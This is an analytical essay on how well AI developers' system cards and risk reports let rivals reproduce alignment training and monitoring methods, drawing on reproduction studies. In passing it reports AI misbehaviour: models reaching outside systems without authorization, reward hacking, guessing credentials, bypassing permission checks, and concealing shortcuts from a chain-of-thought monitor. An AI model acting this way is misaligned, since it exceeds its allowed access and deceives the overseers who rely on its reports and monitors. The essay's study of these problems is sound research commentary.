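# Why system cards and risk reports do not let other AI developers reproduce safety practices

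## The documents, their readers and the claim that they fall short

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish long safety documents describing how they train a model to behave as they intend, how they monitor it in use, and how much danger they believe remains. Researchers at competing companies read these documents, partly to find methods they could use themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported that these readers generally find less detail than they could use. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, a safety method that works at one company may stay there while competitors train equally capable models without it.

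### What companies publish

In a research paper, a company's researchers report what they did, on what data, and with what result. Companies now publish many of these papers as posts on their own websites. A recent example is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On four occasions, Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. The paper explains how the researchers searched the company's records for further cases.

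A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The alignment assessment, the company's account of how far the model behaves as intended, takes up 49 pages. The section on training data and process takes up less than a page, and one sentence in it covers alignment training: after pretraining, the model "underwent rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to bring its behaviour into line with Claude's constitution, a published statement of values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" in the same section of November's card.

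In a risk report, a developer argues how large a given risk from its models is and presents its evidence. Anthropic issues a system card with every model release and a risk report at intervals. The risk report covers all the company's models at once and describes the safeguards in more depth. In the company's trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned autonomous action "very low, but not fully negligible", and presented the exercise as practice for obligations that might come later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is more detailed. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without anyone noticing. An appendix describes how the company monitors the models it uses internally.

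In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research asks companies to compile the evidence about current and near-future risk in risk reports, rather than write "safety cases" in which they argue that their systems are safe. A company's system cards and risk reports both draw on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

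System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a standard record to accompany any trained model, with a smile detector and a detector of toxic language as its two worked examples. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the record had nine sections, on matters such as metrics, training data and ethical considerations. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives the intended length as "a page or two". In 2022 Meta began to document whole systems, arguing that most products combine several models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) counted 22 Meta system cards, most of them explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for the documents that accompany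 their large models, which are mostly accounts of safety testing. The card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had 244 pages, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, and the June card for the next models had 319, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI nevertheless still listed the June models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

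### What a rival would have to copy

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of behaving. Alignment training refers to the stages meant to make the model behave as its developer intends.

A developer usually starts by writing down the behaviour it wants, as Anthropic did in its constitution. People, or another model, then write example conversations in which an assistant behaves that way, and the model learns to imitate them. The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code against tests, a person who chooses the better of two answers,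 or a second model that checks each answer against written instructions. Anthropic engages people for the human comparisons through outside platforms. The developer repeats all this across many practice settings, called environments, and has to choose the data mix, which is the proportion of coding, conversation, requests the model ought to refuse, and other material.

Graders make mistakes, and a model learns from those mistakes as readily as from correct scores. For example, a model can earn a high score by deleting a failing test so that the remaining tests pass, which researchers call reward hacking. A model may also recognise that a grader is scoring it and behave accordingly. Anthropic's September card has sections on both problems. Knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning and a constitution is therefore not enough to reproduce its model's behaviour. An engineer would also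 need to know the wording of the grader's instructions, the faults the developer found in its environments and how it repaired them, the data mix, and the order of the stages.

Monitoring means using software or people to check a model's actions or written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model produces before it answers or acts. In a common arrangement, software logs everything, a filter that needs little compute discards most of it, a model reads the rest and rates how suspicious it looks, and people examine the worst cases.

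Anthropic's researchers searched for further incidents in about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2 percent. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. An earlier, quicker search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the batch containing the fourth incident. Another company might learn more from that miss than from the final count, because it shows where a plausible search method fails.

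Searches of this kind happen after the event. In its August risk report, Anthropic distinguishes this asynchronous monitoring from blocking interventions, which act before any harm is done. These interventions include sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what a model can reach, and blocking classifiers, which are models that sort text or actions into categories and stop those in a prohibited category.

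Monitoring and training also interfere with each other. If a monitor reads the chain of thought during training and every alarm lowers the model's score, the model can raise its score either by no longer misbehaving or by avoiding only the words that set off the alarm. Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2026, when it added a classifier to its training environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes this classifier as "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". Engineers at other developers can learn from that phrase that Anthropic modified the classifier, but not how, which they would need to know to build it themselves.

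### Five kinds of reader

Most of the public learns about these documents through the press, which reports their conclusions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reduced the 186-page August risk report to a powerful model that the company would not release and a rating that had moved from "very low" to "low". That may be enough for a reader who wants to know whether things are getting better or worse.

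Customers need to know what a system is for and where it fails so that they can add their own checks. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat consider the description of limitations and known biases perhaps the most actionable part of a card for a company adopting a system, because it shows where to add a guardrail or have a person check the output.

Regulators and legislators want reasons to believe what companies tell them. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company had not ruled out that a model could reach the correct conclusion about its situation and then reason its way past that conclusion. The office had asked for evidence other than transcripts. Officials also want to compare companies. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications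 and Information Administration (NTIA), prefers standard, regular disclosure to letting each company choose what to reveal, and suggests that some information could go to the government in confidence.

Scientists outside the companies need the data behind a conclusion and an explanation of how it was analyzed, so that they can disagree with the conclusion. Cotra writes that these scientists struggle to take part in discussions of standards because companies know so much more than they do.

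Regulators and engineers at a rival developer both ask for "more detail", but the engineers need instructions. For a monitor that reads chains of thought, the regulator wants to know how much of the model's activity it covers, how often it catches misbehaviour that testers have planted, and who besides the company has checked those figures. The engineer wants the prompt that the reviewing model receives, the score at which it raises an alarm, the number of false alarms a day, the running cost, and the versions that the company tried and dropped. A company could answer the regulator in full and still give the engineer almost no help in building the monitor. A working prompt, on its own, would also give the regulator little reason to trust the company. NTIA concluded more generally that disclosures should come at several levels of depth for different readers, though it had a broad range of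 audiences in mind and did not focus on rival engineers.

### Cotra's claim

Cotra wrote after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, when a number of researchers and company leaders wanted to slow AI development. Much of the discussion was about having outsiders verify companies' commitments. Cotra thought this was premature because keeping the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry, and nobody can write those without knowing what each company does now and how well it works.

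Companies must understand a competitor's safety practice well enough to "replicate it on their own stack and learn whether it works for them". A stack is a developer's models, data, training code and serving systems. Sharing detail privately with a competitor is very hard, socially and legally, so companies learn about one another's work mainly from what they publish. Cotra often talks to researchers who go to other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports for help with practical problems in alignment training and monitoring. Cotra finds that these documents mostly stop short of "the nitty gritty" and so help these readers less than they could. The proposed remedy, evidence transparency, is to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion about risk.

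The evidence is one informed person's report of many conversations, not a survey. Cotra does not say how many researchers made the complaint or which methods they had in mind. The researchers who talk to an evaluator may care more about safety methods than their colleagues do, and METR's own work depends on companies being open with outsiders. But someone in Cotra's position hears from people at several competing companies, which few of those people can do themselves. Cotra's wording is mild, since documents that are less helpful than they could be may still help somewhat, and measuring how much would require actual attempts to rebuild a method.

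Even if Cotra is right that the documents lack detail, she could be wrong about how safety practices spread between developers. If engineers who change employers take most of the know-how with them, the missing detail matters less than she supposes.

### Knowing, rebuilding and getting the same effect

"Replicate" can mean three things, each harder to achieve than the last. The first is knowing that a rival does something, for example that it scans its transcripts in two stages. This is useful because engineers learn that someone thought the idea worth funding. The second is implementing the method on another stack from its description, without the original code or data. The third is achieving the same safety effect, so that the rebuilt monitor catches about as much misbehaviour as the original did, or the newly trained model behaves about as well.

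A company can rebuild a method faithfully and still not get the same effect. Its models may write their reasoning differently, or its environments may reward other kinds of cheating. That result would be valuable to anyone writing standards, since it shows that the method does not generalize. But it shows this only if the rebuild was faithful. If engineers had to guess half of the settings and the monitor then performs badly, they cannot tell whether the method is weak or they guessed wrong.

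To check for the same effect, a developer also needs a figure to compare with, and published figures can be hard to use for this. In its September card, Anthropic reports that monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A competitor that finds a rate ten times higher on its own systems may have a worse model or a monitor that catches more, and it cannot tell which without knowing how much Anthropic's monitor misses.

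### Accounts and manuals

Companies can reasonably object that they write system cards and risk reports to account for their decisions, so it is unfair to judge these documents as manuals. The record mostly supports this. Anthropic publishes its evaluations and risk reports under commitments in its own safety framework, and has another framework for complying with California and European Union rules. NTIA discussed model and system cards as inputs to accountability. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* describes system cards as "documents of evidentiary translation", which make a company's internal testing and judgement public, and finds them weakest where a reader can see the conclusion but too little of how the company reached it. A card could explain that fully and still be no use to an engineer trying to reproduce the company's safety practices.

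This answers any charge that the companies failed at what they set out to do, but it does not answer Cotra's point, which is about what researchers at other companies look for in these documents when they have little else. Developers were also among the intended readers from the start. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* says they could compare a model's results with others and "make decisions about training their own system". But the paper offered them only comparison, and a competitor's results can show a developer that it is behind without showing it what to do.

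The reply is weakest for research papers, because scientists publish methods partly so that others can repeat the work. A paper on alignment training falls short of its own field's standard if other researchers cannot reproduce the training from it.

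## What happened when others tried to use published methods

Researchers have often tried to rebuild published methods from their descriptions, and their results show how much a reader can reproduce from a document. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes one of the largest efforts, in which Raff alone tried over six years to implement 255 machine learning papers without looking at their authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if Raff's own program confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. By that standard, 162 papers (63.5 percent) were reproduced.

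Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful reproduction. Readability, measured by the number of readings Raff needed to complete an implementation, had the strongest relationship. Raff reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training starts, were also reproduced more often. Large companies do all their alignment training on computing clusters, and Raff reproduced none of the papers that needed a cluster, despite having access to one. Raff suspected that these papers leave out how the cluster was organized, but could not confirm it.

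For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors, often to ask about ambiguous notation, a missing step or an unstated setting. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may not fully explain the difference, since authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. Still, an engineer who is stuck on a competitor's paper usually has nobody to ask.

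This evidence comes from one implementer with particular interests, and many of the papers described small, classical algorithms. Later work suggests that even having the code may not be enough to reproduce a result. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study by Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and had a success rate of 25 percent.

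### How one missing detail changes a result

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a "reward model" trained to predict which of two answers people would choose. In 2020 OpenAI used this method to teach models to summarize Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reimplemented that work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and listed more than 20 details that an implementer has to get right, including how a summary ends.

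Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a special end token marks where a text stops. Training programs handle many texts at once in blocks of equal length, so they fill out shorter texts with padding tokens and exclude those tokens from training. Many engineers use the end token as padding to avoid defining another token. The program then excludes every end token, including the real one at the end of each summary. As a result, the model isn't trained to stop, and it often keeps writing after the summary is complete.

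The fault then affects the next stage. A reward model produces a number at every token of a summary, but it is trained so that only the number at the end token is meaningful. Huang and colleagues print one summary that has 0.65 at the end token and −4.87 at the first word, and they found negative numbers almost everywhere except at the end. If a summary has no end token, its score is undefined, and reinforcement learning will push the model towards whatever number the program uses instead, even though that number is unrelated to quality. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI avoided this by cutting each summary at its end token and giving a fixed score of −1 to any summary without one. An engineer who missed the point about padding would see training go wrong two stages later, and might well blame the reinforcement learning.

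The researchers reproducing OpenAI's work had to work out other details. OpenAI trained for a million episodes on a dataset of 116,722 posts, so the researchers made "an educated guess" that it had gone through the data repeatedly. The original paper also left a square root out of the formula for the reward model's starting weights, which they noticed because it was in the code.

The rebuild succeeded. Its two larger models, with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, and with GPT-3.5 as judge, the best model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. But Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's code, its datasets and a trained model to compare with. They chose this older task partly because the open-source community had found it very hard to reproduce the RLHF training OpenAI later used for general assistants.

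### Constitutional AI on smaller models

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives outside readers unusually good material. A model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle and then rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A grader model then applies a principle to pick the less harmful of two answers, and the developer uses these choices for reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote 16 principles for the first stage, and Anthropic released its prompts and a large set of harmful questions. The paper also reports that the model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision.

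In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, compared with about 52 billion for Anthropic's model. Zhang used Anthropic's questions and principles but had to find substitutes for much of the rest. Anthropic had started from a model it had already trained to be helpful, so Zhang first trained Llama on a public set of instructions and answers. Zhang used GPT-4o as the grader. For the reinforcement learning stage, Zhang used direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler technique that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

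Much of the safety effect carried over. The share of harmful test requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average score for conversation quality also fell, by 9.8 percent, and Zhang compares this loss of helpfulness to the one in the original study. However, the finished model sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the rewritten answers ended in repeated emojis. The model had learned the repetition and applied it to whole sentences.

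Zhang concludes that small models may be too weak to improve themselves in this way. The experiment cannot establish that, because Zhang changed the model's size, its starting data and the training technique together, and did not retrain on cleaned data. It does show how someone can follow the paper closely and still end up with flawed data. Anthropic's researchers could hardly have warned about this problem, since, according to Zhang, their larger model did not have it.

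Small changes to the prompts also matter. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) adapted the critique instructions for several small models. One of them, Google's Gemma-2, has no separate place for the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When the researchers put those instructions at the start of the user's message instead, the model's answers became more harmful, both before and after revision.

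### Deliberative alignment without the policies

In 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall the relevant part of a written safety policy and reason about it before answering. Wang, Tu and colleagues wanted to use the method, but complained in *STAR-1* (2025) that earlier studies had "not provided concrete policies or datasets" and that OpenAI's version relied on proprietary data and an expensive training process.

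Wang and colleagues wrote their own eight policies, drawing on the public usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 public sources and had about 41,000 left after removing duplicates. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, received each request with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results, and the researchers kept the best thousand, balanced by topic and source. They trained directly on these examples, without reinforcement learning. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

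They tried the data on five smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Across four safety tests, the share of safe responses rose by an average of 40 percentage points. It rose from 35.8 to 90.3 percent for the smallest model and from 68.4 to 96.1 percent for the largest. Scores on reasoning tasks fell by about one point.

This result strongly supports the idea of training a model to reason about a policy, but it provides little evidence about OpenAI's own method, because the policies, data, grader and training process were all different.

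Other teams made different substitutions. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a group of AI agents that deliberate over a policy until they agree, in place of a costly reasoning model, and its researchers trained Mixtral and Qwen models on the output. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the reasoning comes from a stronger model than the one being trained, whereas OpenAI had used the same model for both. That paper traces unsafe behaviour in the trained models to the base models they started from. If this is right, two developers who start from different base models could follow the same instructions exactly and still get models that behave differently.

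### Character training from a public outline

Outsiders had even less information about character training, the part of alignment training that gives an assistant its manner and apparent values, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training* that Anthropic's version builds on Constitutional AI but that the company has not disclosed its full implementation. One of the four authors, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic, but the paper relies on public descriptions of the company's method.

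Maiya and colleagues designed their own procedure. For each of 11 characters, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model played the character and answered a set of prompts, and the model in training answered the same prompts without any instructions. The researchers then used DPO to train the second model to prefer the larger model's answers. The trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on these texts. They did this with models from Meta, Alibaba and Google that had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

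No established test existed for this kind of training, so the researchers created one. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, had another model guess the choice from the answer, and used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. The same method had given models from three companies similar characters, which is good evidence that a fully specified method can transfer from one developer's models to another's. Performance on common benchmarks hardly changed.

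However, these are measures of character, which is only partly a matter of safety. One of the 11 characters the researchers successfully trained was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and trained models, so another developer can now reproduce their procedure exactly, but still wouldn't know how close it is to Anthropic's.

### What AI agents can rebuild from a paper

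AI agents now do much of this kind of work. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference without the authors' code, and the best agent scored 21 percent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on a subset also attempted by human experts, the best agent scored 27 percent and the experts scored 41 percent. OpenAI's team wrote the scoring criteria with help from the papers' authors, who clarified their methods and shared additional materials, so even those criteria drew on more than the published text.

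*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,921 of those criteria with the papers themselves and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4 percent of them. For criteria about writing code, the figure was 37.3 percent. Missing hyperparameters made up about a quarter of all the gaps. Liu and colleagues are promoting a new format for publishing research, so they have some interest in finding gaps in papers, but the criteria they used came from someone else.

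Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, and the tests have become harder. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose one result from each of 100 papers presented at a conference in 2025 and asked agents to reproduce it. The outcome depended heavily on what the papers' authors had released:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
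| Code and data | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so these rates understate what the best agents can do. UniPat AI did test such models in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), on 93 experiments, mostly from fields outside machine learning such as photonics and chemistry. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 59 percent of the weighted criteria on average but fully reproduced only 13 of the experiments. No agent fully reproduced any of 71 others. Here too, each agent had help beyond the paper, in this case the necessary scientific software and a specification of what to produce.

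In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the site AlphaXiv held a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. Hugging Face's guide for the participating agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, says that many AI papers come without code or make claims that are hard to reproduce. Over 19 days, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that they confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12 percent. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers.

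*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) varied how much information Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex received when reproducing a table from a 2014 social-science paper. When the agents had only the description of the methods, at most about 1 percent of their figures matched. When they also had the published results, Codex reached 39 percent on average and Claude Code stayed below 1 percent. With the original analysis code, both came close to 100 percent. A match required three numbers to agree to three decimal places, which is stricter than a reader might often need. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents recovered a large share of published social-science results without the original code. Where they failed, the original paper had often left out a choice that the agent then had to guess.

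### Whether better agents make detail unnecessary

A company could give an agent a competitor's description of a method, let it try hundreds of variants and keep whichever works. This is already cheap. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, a run cost $12.21 on average, mostly for computing time. As agents improve, they may need less information from the description.

Coding agents can largely make up for missing code. They can write the routine parts of a training program, and they can search for an unstated setting if they have a published number to aim at. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow for replicating a paper without its code, in which the agent breaks the paper into separate targets and records evidence for each. Salunkhe and colleagues found that when successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part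 against a figure reported in the paper before using much compute. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without any such check. Better agents will probably make this mistake less often, but they can only run these checks if the paper reports figures for intermediate steps.

Data is a harder problem. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depended on anything inaccessible, and even their most difficult group of papers used public datasets. Their success rates therefore come from easier conditions than an engineer would face in reproducing a company's alignment training, where the data is usually private. An agent can generate new data, as Wang and colleagues did for deliberative alignment, but this changes the method, so the agent has to test from scratch whether it works.

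Most papers also leave out failed experiments, so an agent can learn what failed only by repeating them. Liu and colleagues analyzed 24,008 agent runs on a set of AI research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2 percent of the total cost. When they gave agents records of earlier failures on five open-ended tasks, the agents made faster progress, although the records could also keep a capable agent from trying something new. A company with plenty of computing power can repeat many failed experiments, but that power helps less when a failure looks like a success.

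### When published detail helped

In October 2026, Google described a failure of that kind in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a grader penalized the model for taking unintended shortcuts to complete tasks. The training program accidentally applied this penalty to the model's chain of thought as well.

Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that relied on the chain of thought for monitoring would have seen a large improvement, even though the model had become harder to monitor.

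Engineers elsewhere can use this account without Google's data, code or grader instructions. They can learn from it to look for any route by which a grader can see the chain of thought. They can also learn that counting the shortcuts a model admits to will not reveal the problem, so they also have to examine what the model did. A warning like this can be useful even if it is much shorter than the nearly complete description needed to rebuild a method, which qualifies Cotra's complaint about missing detail.

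Several companies, including Google, have disclosed that they accidentally scored chains of thought during training. Other developers can learn from these disclosures that the mistake is easy to make and that a policy against it is not enough to prevent it. It is harder to tell whether one company's disclosure led the next to inspect its own systems, because companies that train models in similar ways can make and discover the same mistake independently.

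Other developers have adopted some published methods. DPO, published in 2023, is a single formula with one main setting, and it needs only pairs of better and worse answers. Huang and colleagues list three models from different developers that used it within about a year: Zephyr, Tulu and Mixtral. Zhang and Maiya and colleagues also used it. At least one developer has used Constitutional AI. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. In both cases the developers could supply the missing parts themselves, because DPO works with any developer's preference data and Constitutional AI lets each developer write its own principles. Methods whose effect depends on one company's data or grader will be harder for others to adopt.

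### The details a rebuild needs

Eight kinds of detail made a difference in these cases.

- The source of the data. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of one of their reward models ranged from 51 to 77 percent between batches of OpenAI's comparison data, and OpenAI had published little about how the batches differed.
- The grader's instructions and the score at which an example passes. Wang and colleagues kept only examples to which GPT-4o had given full marks on three criteria. When they trained on lower-scoring examples instead, the share of safe responses was 11.9 points lower.
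- The mixing ratio. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on harmful requests alone also refused many harmless ones. Adding up to 915 harmless examples to the original thousand raised the share of harmless requests they answered from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, and lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.
- The stage of training and the type of model. Written reasoning in the training data helped models that already reasoned before answering. Ordinary chat models became safer when Wang and colleagues removed it.
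- The computing power. Salunkhe and colleagues could take an estimate directly from the paper in only 20 of 100 cases. Without one, an engineer cannot tell whether a weak result comes from the method or from stopping too early.
- Ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much that part matters. Without the written reasoning, the safety scores of three reasoning models fell by 18.5 points on average, so another developer knows not to economize there.
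- Failures. Huang and colleagues report two training runs in which a small model earned higher rewards than usual while GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. A reader who knows this will not trust the reward alone.
- The test that measured success. Wang and colleagues discovered the unnecessary refusals only because they used a separate test of borderline requests, and Google's 61 percent would have passed for progress if nobody had counted the shortcuts that the model kept to itself.

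## What the documents say and leave out

An engineer at another company could check a system card for those eight kinds of detail. The groups that score AI companies' safety documents have mostly looked for other things, because they want to know how responsibly a company behaves and how openly it explains its decisions.

### What the published scores measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the broadest scope. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used model cards, research papers and benchmark results, along with a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in each domain. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator.

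Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on the American grade-point scale, which is a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1.

Information sharing is the domain that sounds closest to Cotra's concern. Anthropic earned a B+ in it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and no other company more than a D+. But the domain's ten indicators have little to do with methods. The two technical ones are whether a company publishes its system prompts and whether it publishes a specification of the behaviour it wants from its models. The other eight cover matters such as voluntary commitments, reports of serious incidents to governments, positions on safety legislation, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could do well on all ten without explaining how it trains a model to follow the specification.

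The panel did consider safety methods in its existential safety domain, which includes technical research and internal monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. These grades largely reflect doubts about whether the methods are good enough. Panelists called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected to chain-of-thought monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A company could therefore describe its monitor in full and still fail because the monitor was inadequate.

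*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores a narrower group of documents, the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

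Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51 percent if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion. For risk governance (who decides and who checks), this "peer ceiling" was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. For risk analysis, the ceiling was 28 percent and the median was 17 percent. Copying what competitors have written down could therefore improve a company's governance a great deal but its risk analysis only a little.

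Two of the reasons for the low scores matter to an engineer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe open research directions when they discuss how they would prevent a loss of control over their models. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them in advance, and a competitor can't copy a safeguard that the company hasn't designed yet.

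Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, that they scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. They also say that public commitments benefit other developers, because once one company has committed to a measure, its competitors can no longer easily argue that the measure is impractical.

Both studies measure what companies disclose or promise to the public, and neither group of researchers tried to reproduce the companies' practices. Anthropic ranks first in both, but Maiya and colleagues still had to design their own version of its character training.

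### Alignment training in Anthropic's September card

Anthropic scores highest, so its documents are a fair test of how useful a high-scoring developer's disclosures are to an engineer. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers training in three places: a summary of training data and process, a paragraph on the paid workers who compare answers, and a review of training data within the alignment assessment. The table rates these passages on each of the eight kinds of detail.

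| Detail | Mark | What Anthropic discloses in these passages |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Partly given | Public web pages, public and private datasets, text from other models, and comparisons by paid workers |
| Grader's instructions and passing score | Absent | Nothing on the graders that set the reward |
| Mixing ratio | Absent | "A proprietary mix" |
| Stage of training and type of model | Partly given | Reinforcement learning after pretraining, with coding, computer-use and alignment environments, but not their order |
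| Computing power | Absent | No figure |
| Ablations | Absent | No comparison of training with and without a component |
| Failures | Given | Faulty environments, their effects, and why earlier checks missed them |
| Test that measured success | Partly given | The judge model, short definitions and rates, but not the judge's full prompt |

Some of these marks are matters of judgement. A stricter reader might mark the source of the data as absent, because the list of sources covers all of training and an engineer wants to know which examples taught the model its values. A more generous reader could give partial credit for the mixing ratio, since Anthropic reports that one faulty type of task made up "a small fraction" of the training mix. With either change, the marks would still show that Anthropic discloses more about what went wrong than about what it did.

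The documents describe failures well. In computer-use training, where a model operates a desktop through its graphical interface, some tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model any credentials, so models that guessed a password earned more reward. Anthropic built a separate test from environments without this fault and found that every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in 100 percent of attempts. Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about 20 percent of attempts. In another test of different kinds of shortcut, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15 percent of the time.

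Anthropic then audited every environment in its computer-use training. About half of them rewarded cheating or made it possible, and the company withdrew these from future training runs until it could improve them.

The explanation of why nobody had noticed the shortcuts is the most useful part for another developer. Anthropic had tested the environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts, and it had not rechecked older environments after improving its checks. Engineers elsewhere can look for both mistakes in their own work. The description of the repair is less useful to them. Anthropic reports that a weaker model finds more of the shortcuts when it has much more computing time and particular prompts and tools, but does not say how much time or which prompts. It also added new environments to discourage cheating, but describes them only as "targeted".

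Google's account of accidentally penalizing chain of thought was useful for the same reason. A company can describe a fault in terms that apply to any developer's systems, but the repair usually consists of data and code specific to its own systems.

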